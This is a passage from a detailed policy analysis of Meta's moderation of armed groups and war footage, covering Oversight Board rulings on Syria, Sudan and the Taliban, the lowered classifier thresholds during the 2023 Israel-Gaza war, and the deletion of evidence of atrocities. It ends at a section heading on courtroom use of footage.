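The US government can also effectively veto removals from Meta's list. Meta's *Our Approach To Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, updated in October 2026, sets three conditions for removing a group. The group must have given up violence and hate, must not symbolize them or serve to incite more, and must not be under any of the relevant US designations. A group that has disarmed and entered government but is still under those designations therefore stays on Meta's list until the US government lifts them.

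Meta keeps the full list secret, citing security and legal risks and saying that publication would help dangerous groups get around enforcement. It has also refused to publish how many entries each tier contains, arguing in Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* that the numbers could be misinterpreted without the list itself. The worry about evasion is reasonable for a small network that does not know Meta has noticed it, but much weaker for an army that controls cities and whose official pages keep disappearing. Users can look up many of the entries in the public US lists, but not the ones Meta has added itself.

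### What users may say, and what reviewers know they may say

Meta calls permitted talk about listed groups "social and political discourse". Its public standard gives examples of news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, such as "Breaking News: Al-Shabab claimed responsibility for the attack in Somalia". The Intercept (2023) reported that when Meta introduced the broader exception in August 2023, it sent the revised language to its staff but disclosed little of it to users.

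The Syrian case revealed the longer internal list. Along with ceasefires, disaster relief and satire, it covers elections, the work of parliaments and governments, international agreements, local services, human rights and legal discussion. The public standard mentions human rights and satire elsewhere, in narrower terms. Most of the remaining categories concern what governments do. Meta evidently understood that some listed groups run territory and that the people living there need to talk about schools and water, but it told this to its reviewers and gave residents no way of knowing it.

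Every exception depends on the user making the post's purpose clear. If the reviewer cannot tell, Meta removes the post. The US English version of the rule used to say that Meta "may" remove unclear posts, but since December 2021 it has listed removal as the default. Meta told the Oversight Board that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent, because this reduces subjectivity and bias. That is a serious argument, since thousands of reviewers would judge users' motives inconsistently, and probably less accurately in unfamiliar dialects. But the rule disadvantages anyone who writes briefly, as well as reporters, who are trained to leave condemnation out.

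### Earlier tests: Azov, the Taliban and "shaheed"

Meta banned the Azov Regiment in 2019 as a Tier 1 hate group, in the same tier as Islamic State and the Ku Klux Klan. In 2022, Meta let users praise Azov's defence of Ukraine but still barred the regiment from recruiting or publishing its own statements, as The Intercept (2022) reported. Users still could not praise Azov's violence, so it was unclear what kind of battlefield success they could applaud. Dia Kayyali of the nonprofit Mnemonic objected that Meta should always assess groups in context instead of making a special exception for one moment.

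In January 2023, Meta removed the Azov Regiment from its list of dangerous organizations. A Meta spokesperson said the war had changed circumstances and that the regiment did not meet the criteria, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Meta: Azov Regiment no longer meets criteria for dangerous organization*. Ukraine's government had long negotiated for the change, an advantage that few listed groups have. Azov's founder, Andriy Biletsky, and his far-right party remained on the list. In December 2022, before the change, a user had posted "where is Azov?" and called for the return of more than 700 captured soldiers. The Oversight Board's *Azov Removal* explains that Meta removed the post, although its rules already allowed discussion of the human rights of a listed group's members, and restored it only after the Board asked about it.

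The Taliban posed a different problem because they had become the government. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced girls' schools would reopen in March, which they did not. According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), two reviewers judged the post to be praise of terrorists. Meta's guidance then defined praise to include anything that "makes people think more positively about" a listed group, and a promise to educate girls arguably does that. The page's administrator could not create public content for three days and lost access to live video for longer. Meta reversed the decision after the Board selected the case.

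The ruling also describes unannounced exceptions that Meta had made. For a short period ending on 3 September 2021, just after the Taliban took Kabul, users could post the Taliban's public statements even if they did not condemn, neutrally discuss or report on them. Meta had therefore suspended its ban on channeling once before, when an armed group was taking over a country, but it did not do so in Syria in 2024.

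The Arabic word "shaheed" probably led to more removals on Meta's platforms than any other word or phrase. It is often translated as "martyr", but people also use it for victims of accidents and for soldiers who die in war, and it is a given name. Meta removed posts that used it to refer to a person on the list, even in a news report. In March 2024, the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* advised Meta to remove such posts only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement about using or carrying one, or a reference to an attack that Meta had designated. Meta had proposed six signals. It tested the Board's three on real posts, found that they caught the most harmful content, and agreed to adopt them.

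Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* cites an evaluation by the Board's data team, which found that among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose 19.5 percent. This increase suggests the old rule had suppressed a good deal of speech, though it does not measure how much of the new speech was harmless.

Meta's list of designated groups had also affected Syrians. The Oversight Board's *Syria protest* (2024) describes an Instagram video that Meta removed, which urged people to resist Assad. The Board's *Link to Wikipedia Article on Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* concerns a Facebook comment that Meta removed for linking to the group's Wikipedia entry. Meta restored both after the Board brought them to its attention.

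### Two speeches from the offensive

On 28 November 2024, the second day of the offensive, a user who described themselves as a journalist posted a short video of an HTS commander, Abu Zubair al-Shami, in fatigues and a face covering. Al-Shami listed the crimes of the Assad regime, announced a new phase of the revolution, and told rebel fighters to "attack your enemies and suffocate them". He told Assad's soldiers that they could only "be killed, flee or defect". The user named al-Shami in the caption and added two hashtags, one for the rebel command and one for the operation. Another user reported the post almost immediately, and Meta removed it within 15 minutes, after almost 5,000 views.

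On 7 December, the administrator of a public page posted a photograph of the HTS leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, with an extract from the speech he had given that day and no caption. Al-Sharaa congratulated his fighters on freeing prisoners, told them to leave the captured cities to the police, and urged them to "not waste a single bullet except in the chests of your enemy". He said Damascus was waiting for them. Meta's software detected and removed the post within minutes. HTS entered Damascus the next day.

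Meta gave both users a severe strike, barred them from live video, reduced the visibility of the pages and rejected the users' appeals. Meta argued to the Oversight Board that the video appeared to be HTS's own production and that the user had shared it whole, without any editing that would make it journalism. The caption only repeated the video's contents. The photograph had no caption, so Meta could not tell why the user had posted it. After the Board took the cases, Meta added that both posts also broke its rule against incitement because they called for killing Assad's soldiers.

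The photograph's owner asked the Board why Meta had allowed pictures and quotations of Assad throughout the war but not of the man fighting him. The literal reason under Meta's standard was that its list included Assad's opponent but not Assad. But Assad's forces and their allies had killed most of the hundreds of thousands of Syrians who had died since 2011. A 2024 UN report found continuing patterns of war crimes and crimes against humanity by Assad's government, and torture and unlawful killing of civilians by HTS members.

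#### The majority's reasons

The Board agreed with Meta that the posts broke both rules. The posts might have been allowed under the rule on listed groups if the users had added even a brief comment showing that they meant to discuss the speeches. A majority still held that Meta should have left the posts up under a newsworthiness allowance. It wanted a "scaled" allowance, which covers everyone who shares the same material, rather than a narrow one, which covers only a single post.

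This remedy was demanding by Meta's standards. Meta granted 68 allowances in the year to June 2022 and 69, including 17 scaled ones, in the following year. The number then fell to 32, and in the months before Assad's fall Meta granted none for Syria or anywhere else.

The majority based its decision on how likely the posts were to cause harm. The two speakers had great influence over HTS fighters, but the people who posted their words did not, and neither speaker asked civilians to join the fighting. HTS would attack Assad's army whether or not a third party repeated its orders on Facebook. The television coverage available to people under the regime showed a strong government and weak opponents. They could learn from the posts that an offensive had begun, that the rebels had taken cities and opened prisons, and that Damascus was next. A family deciding whether to leave the capital on 7 December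 could use that information.

The majority also defended the lack of commentary. People write briefly in an emergency, and their readers usually know the context. People in Syria also had reason to stay silent because the regime arrested people for their posts. Under its rule, Meta asked users to state their attitude to the rebels publicly, which could endanger them whichever attitude they stated.

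SMEX (2025), a digital rights organization in the region, told the Board that rebel updates served the rebels' own purposes but were still vital for staying informed. It recalled that al-Sharaa had also asked his fighters to show mercy and not take revenge, and that the rebels had called on Syrian soldiers to defect. From such messages, people on the other side can learn what may happen to them if the rebels win. People need to know what the commander has promised, even though his promises may prove false.

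#### The dissent

A minority would have upheld both removals. It described the posts as orders to kill from senior leaders of an organization that had recently committed serious violations, addressed to followers who were likely to obey. It considered civilians to be among the "enemies" at risk. It also argued that the posts contained little information that would help civilians stay safe, and that Syrians could find more objective updates elsewhere on social media. If Meta let third parties repeat such speeches without comment, the minority reasoned, the ban on HTS accounts would be much less effective because HTS could reach the same audience through its sympathizers.

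The minority is right that the posts had little news value. A sentence reporting that HTS had announced an advance on Damascus would have given readers most of the useful information without the line about bullets, and Meta's rules would have allowed it. But if the same speech is acceptable when captioned "breaking news", the missing caption does not make deaths more likely, which weakens the case for removal. The argument about sympathizers is stronger. A group with thousands of supporters can distribute every speech within minutes, and an outsider cannot easily tell supporters acting as an informal press office from worried residents. The majority's answer works best for a few weeks in a fast-moving war, and less well as a permanent rule for an organization whose propaganda recruits people far from any front.

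### Information asymmetry

Meta's rules created an imbalance between the two sides in Syria, which the Board called "information asymmetry." Assad's government could have accounts, but HTS could not. Anyone could quote Assad without comment, but quoting al-Sharaa the same way led to a severe strike. Meta also allows certain threats against listed groups but not against regular armies, so a supporter of the regime could wish death on HTS fighters more freely than a supporter of the rebels could wish it on Assad's soldiers. These rules applied regardless of how either side was behaving at the time.

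The difference between governments and armed groups exists independently of Meta's rules. States have embassies and ministries that the rest of the world must deal with, and a platform that banned every government with a record of war crimes would cut off a great deal of official information. Silencing both sides would have left Syrians knowing even less. The Board chose to loosen the restrictions on the weaker side's words during the crisis while leaving the ban on its accounts in place.

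Meta eventually loosened its rules for al-Sharaa. On 25 February 2025, soon after he became interim president, it issued confidential guidance that let users share his speeches, decisions and interviews if he was acting as president. On 20 May it extended this to other references to him, including positive ones. Meta still removed support for HTS itself, and it had no similar guidance for any of al-Sharaa's ministers, many of whom came from HTS. Users learned of the policy only because the Board mentioned it when announcing the two cases. The Board found that a rule in force but unknown to users fails the test of legality.

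The guidance would not have protected the December photograph, because al-Sharaa was still a rebel commander when he gave that speech. Syrians could quote him freely only after he had won, when his government could also publish through official channels, and not during the week when his intentions were hardest to learn any other way.

### What the Board asked for

The Oversight Board made three recommendations. The first was that Meta add a measure to its Crisis Policy Protocol to correct such imbalances, for instance by suspending the ban on sharing a listed group's statements, or at least the account strikes for breaking it, and announce whenever it does so. The second was that Meta study how the ban affects civilians' access to information and their safety, using a sample of removed posts from several wars. The third was the request for a report on international humanitarian law.

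Meta agreed to restore the posts, and in its December 2025 reply it agreed to assess whether the crisis measure was feasible. It classed the study as "implementing in part", but said it was collecting opinions from outside experts, did not expect to do formal research on the subject, and would provide no further updates. The Board had recommended a quantitative study of removed posts, so this is close to a refusal. Without such a study, nobody outside Meta can say whether the Syrian cases were typical. Meta also made a partial commitment on humanitarian law, for which it referred the Board to its human rights reports.

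Meta's earlier promises about the list are a reason for caution. In *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (June 2024), Meta committed to linking to the public US lists in its standard. It had still not done so sixteen months later, when the Board ruled on the Syrian posts.

The United States revoked HTS's designation as a foreign terrorist organization on 8 July 2025, while the cases were pending. The UN designation was still in force when the Board ruled in October, and Meta was considering whether to remove HTS from its own list.

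### Sudan, where the Board went the other way

In April 2024, the Oversight Board had ruled on a similar question in *Sudan's Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* and found that Meta should have removed the post. The case concerns the war that began in April 2023 between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. Meta put the RSF in Tier 1 on 11 August 2023. The United States had not designated the group, so a user who checked the American lists would not have found it.

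Sixteen days later, a Facebook user posted a video of armed men holding a captive in the back of a military vehicle. One of them said he belonged to the RSF, described the captive as a foreigner fighting for the army, and promised to hunt down the army's leaders and anyone else working against the RSF. Three users reported the post. Meta's systems gave it low scores for severity and likely reach, and closed the reports without human review. Meta removed the video about two months later, after the Board asked about it.

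| | Syrian posts | Sudanese video |
|---|---|---|
| What they show | Two leaders giving speeches | A fighter speaking beside a captive whose face is visible |
| Who is under threat | Assad's soldiers | The army's leaders and anyone working against the RSF |
| The user's own words | A neutral caption on one, none on the other | A caption calling the other side "devilish" |
| News for civilians | An offensive, captured cities, the next target | One capture and a statement of plans |
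| Time until removal | Minutes | About two months |
| The Board's ruling | Meta was wrong to remove them | Meta was wrong to leave it up |

The captive's appearance in the video is enough to justify a different result. International humanitarian law protects prisoners from public exposure, and Meta has a separate rule against revealing their identity. Meta would have had to remove the video even if the RSF had not been on any list.

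The Board also held that removing the video for channeling was necessary and proportionate, but its reasoning is hard to reconcile with the later Syrian ruling. In the Sudanese case, it treated quoting a violent listed group without comment as dangerous in itself. It did not ask whether one user's copy added to the danger, the question that decided the Syrian case. Yet it had heard similar evidence about access to information. Sudanese civilians used Facebook to find safe routes and learn where fighting had broken out, and the RSF controlled large areas. Experts told the Board that the ban made RSF updates harder to find. The ban also pushed the group towards unofficial personal accounts, which observers found harder to monitor.

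The caption is a better reason for distinguishing the cases on this point. "Devilish Brotherhood brigades" suggests that the user shared the speaker's hostility, whereas the Syrian users gave no sign of what they thought. The targets also differed, although the Board did not rely on this. The Syrian commanders' threats were more lethal, but the majority read them as aimed at an enemy army. A threat to seize anyone working against the RSF could easily include civilians, and the group had already detained thousands of people during the war.

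Without the captive and the hostile caption, the Sudanese video would have been a close call under the majority's reasoning in the Syrian case, so the dissenters were right that the Board had changed its approach. The later approach is better for reposts because the Board considers what removal would achieve, but it requires knowledge of the local media and the course of the war. A reviewer with a few seconds per post lacks that knowledge, so Meta would have to decide in advance, for a whole conflict, that the ordinary default does not apply.

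### What US law requires

Meta might object that US law limits how far it can relax these rules. The Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* records that the Board asked for comments on how US law on supporting terrorist organizations relates to Meta's policies. Some commenters replied that Meta was using the law as an "excuse" for a ban on praise that the law did not require.

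The commenters were largely right on this point. The main federal statute makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support or resources" to a group that the State Department has designated as a foreign terrorist organization. The phrase covers money, weapons, training, expert advice, communications equipment and any "service". The provider must know that the group is designated or that it engages in terrorism, but need not intend to further terrorism.

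In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that Congress could use the statute to bar American activists from teaching the Kurdistan Workers' Party, a designated group, how to settle disputes peacefully through international law, because the activists would be working with the group. The Court interpreted the ban as covering only support given in coordination with a designated group or under its direction, so people who act independently remain free to discuss such a group and even to praise it.

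On that reading, a Syrian journalist who reposts a commander's speech on their own initiative is not serving HTS, and a platform that hosts the post is even further removed from the group. The statute does not require platforms to search for such posts or delete them. Knowingly giving a designated group its own account is riskier, since the company would be providing a service to the group itself.

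In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the attackers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that the companies had not helped with that attack merely by offering Islamic State the same services as everyone else and having algorithms that recommended its videos in the same way as other content. The ruling concerned civil liability and did not settle when hosting a designated group would be a crime. Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from most civil suits over their users' posts, does not prevent federal prosecution.

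Separate sanctions forbid providing services to people and groups designated as global terrorists, but exempt the exchange of information. The Treasury Department interprets this exemption as covering finished works but not material made to order for a sanctioned party.

Meta's ban on channeling goes well beyond this. It covers independent users, as well as groups such as the RSF that the United States had not designated when Meta acted. Caution may justify some of the excess, because Meta cannot always tell an independent user from someone working for the group, and a mistake could lead to a criminal investigation. Other jurisdictions can also require more. European Union rules, for example, require platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

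The distinction between independent and coordinated speech also matters for a company whose AI model produces the text. A model that translates an HTS speech for a reporter, or summarizes it for a frightened resident of Damascus, is helping someone who acts independently of the group. If the company knew that a user worked for a designated group and still let the model draft the group's recruitment appeals, its help would look much more like a service or expert advice to the group. The company will seldom know this from a single request, but it might find out by investigating the account. Section 230 may also protect the company less than it protects platforms, because it covers information that someone else has provided, and the model composes its own answer. The material-support statute does not require a model to refuse to quote, translate or explain a designated group's words, so AI companies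 that restrict this do so by choice.

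## Lower thresholds for automatic removal: Israel and Gaza, October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas led an attack on Israel from Gaza that killed about 1,200 people, and the attackers took roughly 240 hostages. Israel's military campaign in response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. Violent posts surged on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta could not be sure it had enough people to review them. It changed some of its rules and also let its software act on weaker evidence that a post had broken them.

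### How a threshold works

A classifier scores each post on how likely it is to break a rule. The confidence threshold is the score at which the platform acts automatically, such as by removing a post or hiding a comment. Lowering the threshold doesn't change the rule or the classifier, but the platform now acts automatically on posts it would previously have left up or sent to a reviewer, only some of which break the rule.

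Suppose, using invented numbers, that people write 100,000 comments about a war and 5,000 of them break the rules. Suppose also that the scores are accurate, so that roughly three in ten comments scoring about 30% break a rule.

| Threshold | Comments hidden | Violations missed | Permitted comments wrongly hidden | Wrongly hidden, as a share of all hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 3,200 | 200 | 10% |
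| 40% | 5,000 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 28% |
| 25% | 8,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 44% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 40% catches 1,800 more violations but also hides 1,200 more permitted comments. Lowering it further to 25% catches only 900 more violations and hides another 2,100 permitted comments. At 25%, the platform hides fewer than four in every hundred permitted comments, but these make up almost half of everything it hides because permitted comments are so much more common than violations. If the classifier scores a dialect less accurately, people who write in that dialect may fare worse than the table suggests.

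A platform might still choose a 25% threshold if the comments it would otherwise miss were dangerous enough. The same threshold can be reckless for videos, because removing the only video of an air strike may do far more harm than hiding a harmless comment.

A filter that checks requests before they reach an AI model also blocks those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous requests but can block a much larger number of legitimate ones, because most people who ask about bombs or hostages have a legitimate reason.

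### What Meta changed

The best-known figures concern hostile comments on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), published in the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta made its automatic filters stricter after the attack, then stricter again for the Palestinian territories alone. Meta's systems normally needed 80% certainty that a comment broke the rules before hiding it. According to Ynetnews' summary of the Journal's report, *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in the region after hostile comments rose five- to tenfold, and then to 25% for Palestinians.

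Meta told the Journal that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, so it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. This is a coherent idea of equal treatment for readers, since a uniform threshold leaves more abuse visible in places that produce more of it. But the lower threshold treats writers unequally. A harmless comment that scored 30% would stay up if an Israeli wrote it and disappear if a Palestinian did. Muslim employees at Meta objected on an internal forum, and one pointed to the gap between the company's words and its actions.

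The comparison with Hebrew was even more lopsided, because a removal threshold has no effect when no classifier is running. A letter to Mark Zuckerberg from the Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024), a US senator, cites the Journal's finding that Meta had not been using its classifier for hostile Hebrew speech on Instagram because it did not work well enough.

Meta also lowered the thresholds for removing posts under its rules on graphic content, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. It told the Oversight Board that these changes covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board's rulings give no figures for the changes. Meta also made it easier for its software to exclude borderline posts, such as images of graphic violence, from recommendations to people who did not follow the accounts that posted them.

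In the first three days, Meta removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items, a daily rate over seven times that of the previous two months (UPI, 2023). It is unclear from this total how much of the increase came from lower thresholds, because there was also far more violent material to find.

In its human rights report for 2023, Meta (2024) admitted that lower thresholds can "inadvertently limit discussion of critical world events" and said it therefore tried to keep such measures temporary and proportionate. It removed some content, including certain kinds of graphic content, without adding strikes to users' accounts, and relaxed its limits on frequent posting so that spam controls would catch fewer ordinary users.

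On 11 December 2023, more than two months after the attack, Meta had still not restored the old thresholds. A BBC investigation a year later, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation finds Facebook restricting content from Palestinian news outlets*, describes internal messages in which an engineer worried that the change to Instagram comments might introduce "a new bias into the system against Palestinian users". Meta confirmed the change and defended it as a response to a "spike in hateful content" from the Palestinian territories. It said it had since reversed the policy changes made at the start of the war, but did not say when.

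### The video from Al-Shifa Hospital

In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It shows people, including children, lying on the ground injured or lifeless. One child has a severe head wound and appears to be dead. The caption blames the "usurping occupation", meaning the Israeli army, and tags human rights and news organizations.

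Meta's software removed the video under the Violent and Graphic Content standard, which banned videos showing internal organs outside a medical setting. The software then rejected the user's appeal because Meta's classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* found that no human had reviewed the post at either stage. Such an appeal is unlikely to correct a classifier's mistake, since it relies on a classifier again.

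After the Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the video and could not tell whether it showed internal organs. Meta also decided that the post should have stayed up even if organs were visible, because the user was raising awareness of the violence. It restored the post behind a warning screen, for adults only, and set its systems to treat identical videos the same way.

The Board suggested that the lower threshold may have made the error more likely, but a video that the classifiers scored with high confidence might well have been removed under the old threshold too. The Board's other explanation is more convincing. Meta's policy allowed graphic footage that condemned or documented abuses, but its rule on internal organs didn't provide for a warning screen, so the automated systems apparently could only remove a video like this or leave it up without one. A platform that expects a lot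 of war footage could keep automatic removal for the highest scores and use warning screens or human review for the rest.

The Board accepted that a sudden crisis can temporarily justify exceptional restrictions, including lower thresholds for removal. But it distinguished the days after 7 October, when attackers were using social media to broadcast their atrocities, from conditions in Gaza a month later. By then, few journalists could enter the territory, its internet connections kept failing, and ordinary users were supplying much of the news. The Board thought safety did not justify erring towards removing footage that raised awareness of possible war crimes. Removing such footage could also mean losing evidence.

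### The hostage video

The Board decided a second case at the same time, which did not involve the threshold. About a week after the attack, a Facebook user posted a video of a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. The caption urged people to watch it to understand the horror of that day. Meta removed the post using a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images and videos the company has already ruled on. The software recognizes uploaded copies and applies the same decision.

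Matching can accurately identify copies of a video and still miss the difference between a kidnapper's boast and a family's appeal. Meta's rule made that difference irrelevant here. Once Meta had designated the attack as terrorism, it banned footage of the moment of attack on visible victims, even if users shared it to condemn the attackers. The Oversight Board's *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* agreed that the ban was justified at first, because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting videos of hostages, people feared that footage of executions would follow, and international humanitarian law protects hostages from public curiosity.

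But the families of hostages soon began sharing such videos to demand their release, and the family of the woman on the motorbike used this one in their campaign. Meta loosened the ban in stages:

- Around 20 October, it allowed the footage with a warning screen, but only from accounts in its "cross-check" programme, which guarantees selected users extra human review.
- On 16 November, it extended the exception to everyone, though only for new posts.
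- On 5 December, it told the public.

Meta said it delayed because it was unsure of its capacity for human review. The Board accepted a staged approach in principle but found this one too slow. It also objected to the use of cross-check, which Meta had described as a way to prevent mistakes but was now using to apply a more permissive rule to selected accounts. The post in this case dated from mid-October, so even the November change did not cover it. Meta restored the post, with a warning screen, only after the Board selected the case.

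### Why the Board objected to hiding the posts from recommendations

These were the Board's first expedited decisions, and they took 12 days, according to PBS's *Meta’s Oversight Board reversed initial decisions to remove 2 videos*. A panel issued them without public comments or a vote of the full Board. In both, it approved the warning screen but objected to Meta excluding screened posts from recommendations, which meant they reached fewer people who didn't already follow the account.

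The Board reasoned that a warning screen lets adults decide whether to look, whereas excluding a post from recommendations denies many of them that choice. Meta had already barred minors from seeing the videos and had accepted that the users were raising awareness, so the Board found the further loss of reach disproportionate to any benefit.

This argument is persuasive for the hospital video but less so for the hostage video. The Board had just held that footage of identifiable hostages should appear only as a narrow exception, and each recommendation shows a captive's worst moments to more strangers. The best answer to this objection is that the woman's family wanted people to see the video. Meta replied in *Hostages Kidnapped from Israel* (2023) that some categories of content are not eligible for recommendation, and it took no further action.

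### Evidence of uneven enforcement

Two mistaken removals, one of a post sympathetic to Palestinians and one of a post sympathetic to Israelis, are too few to show whether Meta's errors fell more heavily on one side. The best evidence predates the war. In 2021 the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of Facebook's moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, and Meta commissioned one from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy. BSR's review, published in September 2022, covered the violence of May 2021 and concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. Counting per user matters because many more people post in Arabic, so the total would be higher for Arabic even if everyone faced the same risk.

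BSR described the bias it found as unintentional and attributed it partly to Meta's policy on dangerous organizations. Because Hamas governs Gaza, Palestinians discussing their own politics are more likely to mention a listed group. The policy's penalties are also severe, even when a removal is mistaken. BSR's figures cannot measure what happened in October 2023, but they and the Journal's report that Meta's tools struggled with Palestinian Arabic give reason to expect that a general lowering of thresholds would not affect everyone equally.

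Meta (2024) reported in an update on the review that it had completed ten of BSR's 21 recommendations by June 2024 and was still working on five. It had closed the other six, including four that it had already carried out by September 2022. The unfinished work included sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect. Meta added that publishing the update did not mean it accepted any of BSR's findings.

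The most detailed account of moderation in the first weeks of the war is Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). The organization asked social media users for evidence that any viewpoint on Israel and Palestine had been censored. It reviewed the 1,285 reports it had received by 28 November and discarded those with too little evidence or with content that might incite violence or hatred, which left 1,050 cases. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians.

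Some of the errors are hard to explain as close calls. Meta removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam. It took down an image of a dead man holding his dead daughter, both fully clothed, under its rules on nudity. In more than 300 cases, users showed that they could not appeal, often because the appeal button did not work.

The ratio of 1,049 to one is not an estimate of bias, because people chose whether to write in, and supporters of Israel may have been less inclined to write to an organization that accuses it of apartheid. The Hebrew version of the appeal also ran only on X. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases do not necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship. If Meta's description to the Board is right, the lower removal thresholds cannot explain most of the cases, because they applied to content from Israel and Gaza, while the cases came from more than 60 countries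 and were mostly in English. Spam filters and the rules on listed groups are likelier causes. The report is strong evidence that Meta repeatedly made the same kinds of mistake, but it gives little indication of how often.

Meta told Human Rights Watch that its temporary measures could end up "inadvertently limiting harmless or even helpful content" and that it could not always review everything during busy periods. It also said that users outside the European Union could not appeal when it demoted their posts.

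Later research points in the same direction but has similar limits. The Markup's investigation *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024) found that Instagram had demoted images of the war and denied users the option to appeal. News Central reports a BBC analysis in which engagement with 20 Palestinian news organizations on Facebook fell 77% after 7 October, while engagement with 20 Israeli ones rose nearly 37%. The contrast is striking given the demand for news from Gaza, but engagement also depends on how much an outlet can publish and whether its audience has electricity. *Meta Systematically Suppresses Palestinian Voices, Research Finds* (Kishtwari, 2026) reports that the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh and a researcher at Utrecht University studied 3,520 complaints. The collection is larger than Human Rights Watch's, but it also consists of cases that people submitted.

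Only Meta has the numbers that could settle the question. Senator Warren asked in December 2023 how many posts it had removed in Arabic, Hebrew and English. Meta replied in January that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million items in Hebrew and Arabic in the nine days after the attack, but it did not give separate figures for the two languages. In March, her office asked again and also requested the share of removals made by software, the share of Arabic posts from Palestine that Meta had reinstated on appeal, and a list of every place where Meta had changed a threshold in this way in the previous five years.

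## Footage of atrocities and of prisoners of war

Meta could restore the video from Al-Shifa Hospital because it still had a copy. Much of the footage of earlier wars that platforms removed was never restored. Some of it showed attacks that investigators were trying to document, and the people who filmed it had often lost their own copies in the fighting.

### How Syrian war footage disappeared

In January 2014 a Syrian military helicopter dropped a barrel bomb, a metal container full of explosives and shrapnel, on a bakery in al-Bab, in Aleppo province. A local media activist, Abdulsalam, photographed the victims and uploaded the pictures to Facebook within hours, partly to keep them safe. Seven months later Facebook told him it had removed the pictures because other users found them too gory. By then Islamic State had stormed the town, and his hard drive had burned with his office. The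 Intercept's *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) reports that Human Rights Watch was investigating a pattern of such attacks on bakeries, and that one of its researchers thought photographs like these could matter at a trial.

Abdulsalam lost his pictures because people complained about them. In the summer of 2017, YouTube introduced an AI system that looked for possible extremist propaganda and disturbing violent videos without waiting for complaints. Almost overnight, YouTube shut down the channels of some 900 groups and individuals documenting the Syrian war. These included a channel run by Bellingcat, which analyses images from conflict zones, and the channel of the Idlib Media Center, one of the few groups filming in the last province that rebels controlled. A manager there said the center had lost three years of documentation in a moment. YouTube also took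 down material from Airwars, which tracks the toll of air strikes.

As with the later hostage videos from Israel, the same clip could come from an attacker or from someone exposing him. The companies were also under political pressure to act fast. In September 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, demanded that they find a way to remove extremist content within two hours. A company that responds mainly to public criticism will tend to remove too much, because a propaganda video left up can cause a scandal the same day, while years may pass before anyone notices that evidence is missing.

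### How much has gone

Nobody outside the companies knows how much war footage they have removed, but three investigations give some idea. For its 2020 report *Video Unavailable*, Human Rights Watch checked the Facebook, Twitter and YouTube posts it had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007. Of the 5,396 posts, 619 (11 percent) had disappeared. Human Rights Watch asked the companies for access to the missing posts for its archive but did not get it.

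This figure probably understates the losses. The count includes only posts that a researcher had found and cited, so it leaves out anything that software removed within minutes. But a dead link can also mean that the uploader deleted the post.

The Syrian Archive, which the activist Hadi Al Khatib began in his Berlin apartment in 2014, downloads material before it can disappear. It grew into an organization called Mnemonic, which also covers Ukraine, Sudan, Yemen and other conflicts. The BBC's *AI: War crimes evidence erased by social media platforms* (2023) reports that Mnemonic had saved more than 700,000 images from war zones that later vanished from social media. This count is far larger than Human Rights Watch's because Mnemonic copies material in bulk, but both counts omit whatever disappeared before anyone could copy it.

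The BBC also tested the platforms with footage from Ihor Zakharenko, a former travel journalist. He had filmed at least 17 bodies in a Kyiv suburb where Russian troops shot people trying to flee. He posted the videos to answer Russian claims that such scenes were fake, but Facebook and Instagram swiftly removed them. The BBC then uploaded four of his clips to Instagram and YouTube from dummy accounts. Instagram removed three of them within a minute. YouTube first restricted the same three to adults, then removed them ten minutes later. A second attempt to upload them failed, as did an appeal on the grounds that they contained evidence of war crimes.

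Four clips are too few to establish an error rate, and the platforms might have treated an established news account differently. But both companies told the BBC that they could keep graphic war footage online for adults when it served the public interest. YouTube followed that policy in its first response but not in its second. The exception did not help an unknown person posting footage, though such people are often the only ones filming.

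### The pharmacist from Aleppo

In 2013 a Syrian government barrel bomb landed near a pharmacy in Aleppo. The pharmacy's owner, whom the BBC calls Imad, heard cries for help, went out to the market and found bodies and severed limbs. Local television crews filmed the scene, and the footage appeared on YouTube and Facebook.

Years later, when Imad applied for asylum in the European Union, he had to prove with documents that he had been there. He was sure that the cameras had filmed his pharmacy, but online he found only a deleted video. Syrian journalists told the BBC that bombing raids had destroyed their original recordings. But Mnemonic had saved three videos of the attack.

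Imad needed to show that a particular shop stood on a particular street, not to prove who had dropped the bomb. A moderator reviewing the footage for gore could not have known that this detail would matter. Platforms cannot reliably predict which recordings will become useful, or to whom, so they have reason to keep more of them than a search for obvious war crimes would select.

### What makes footage usable in court

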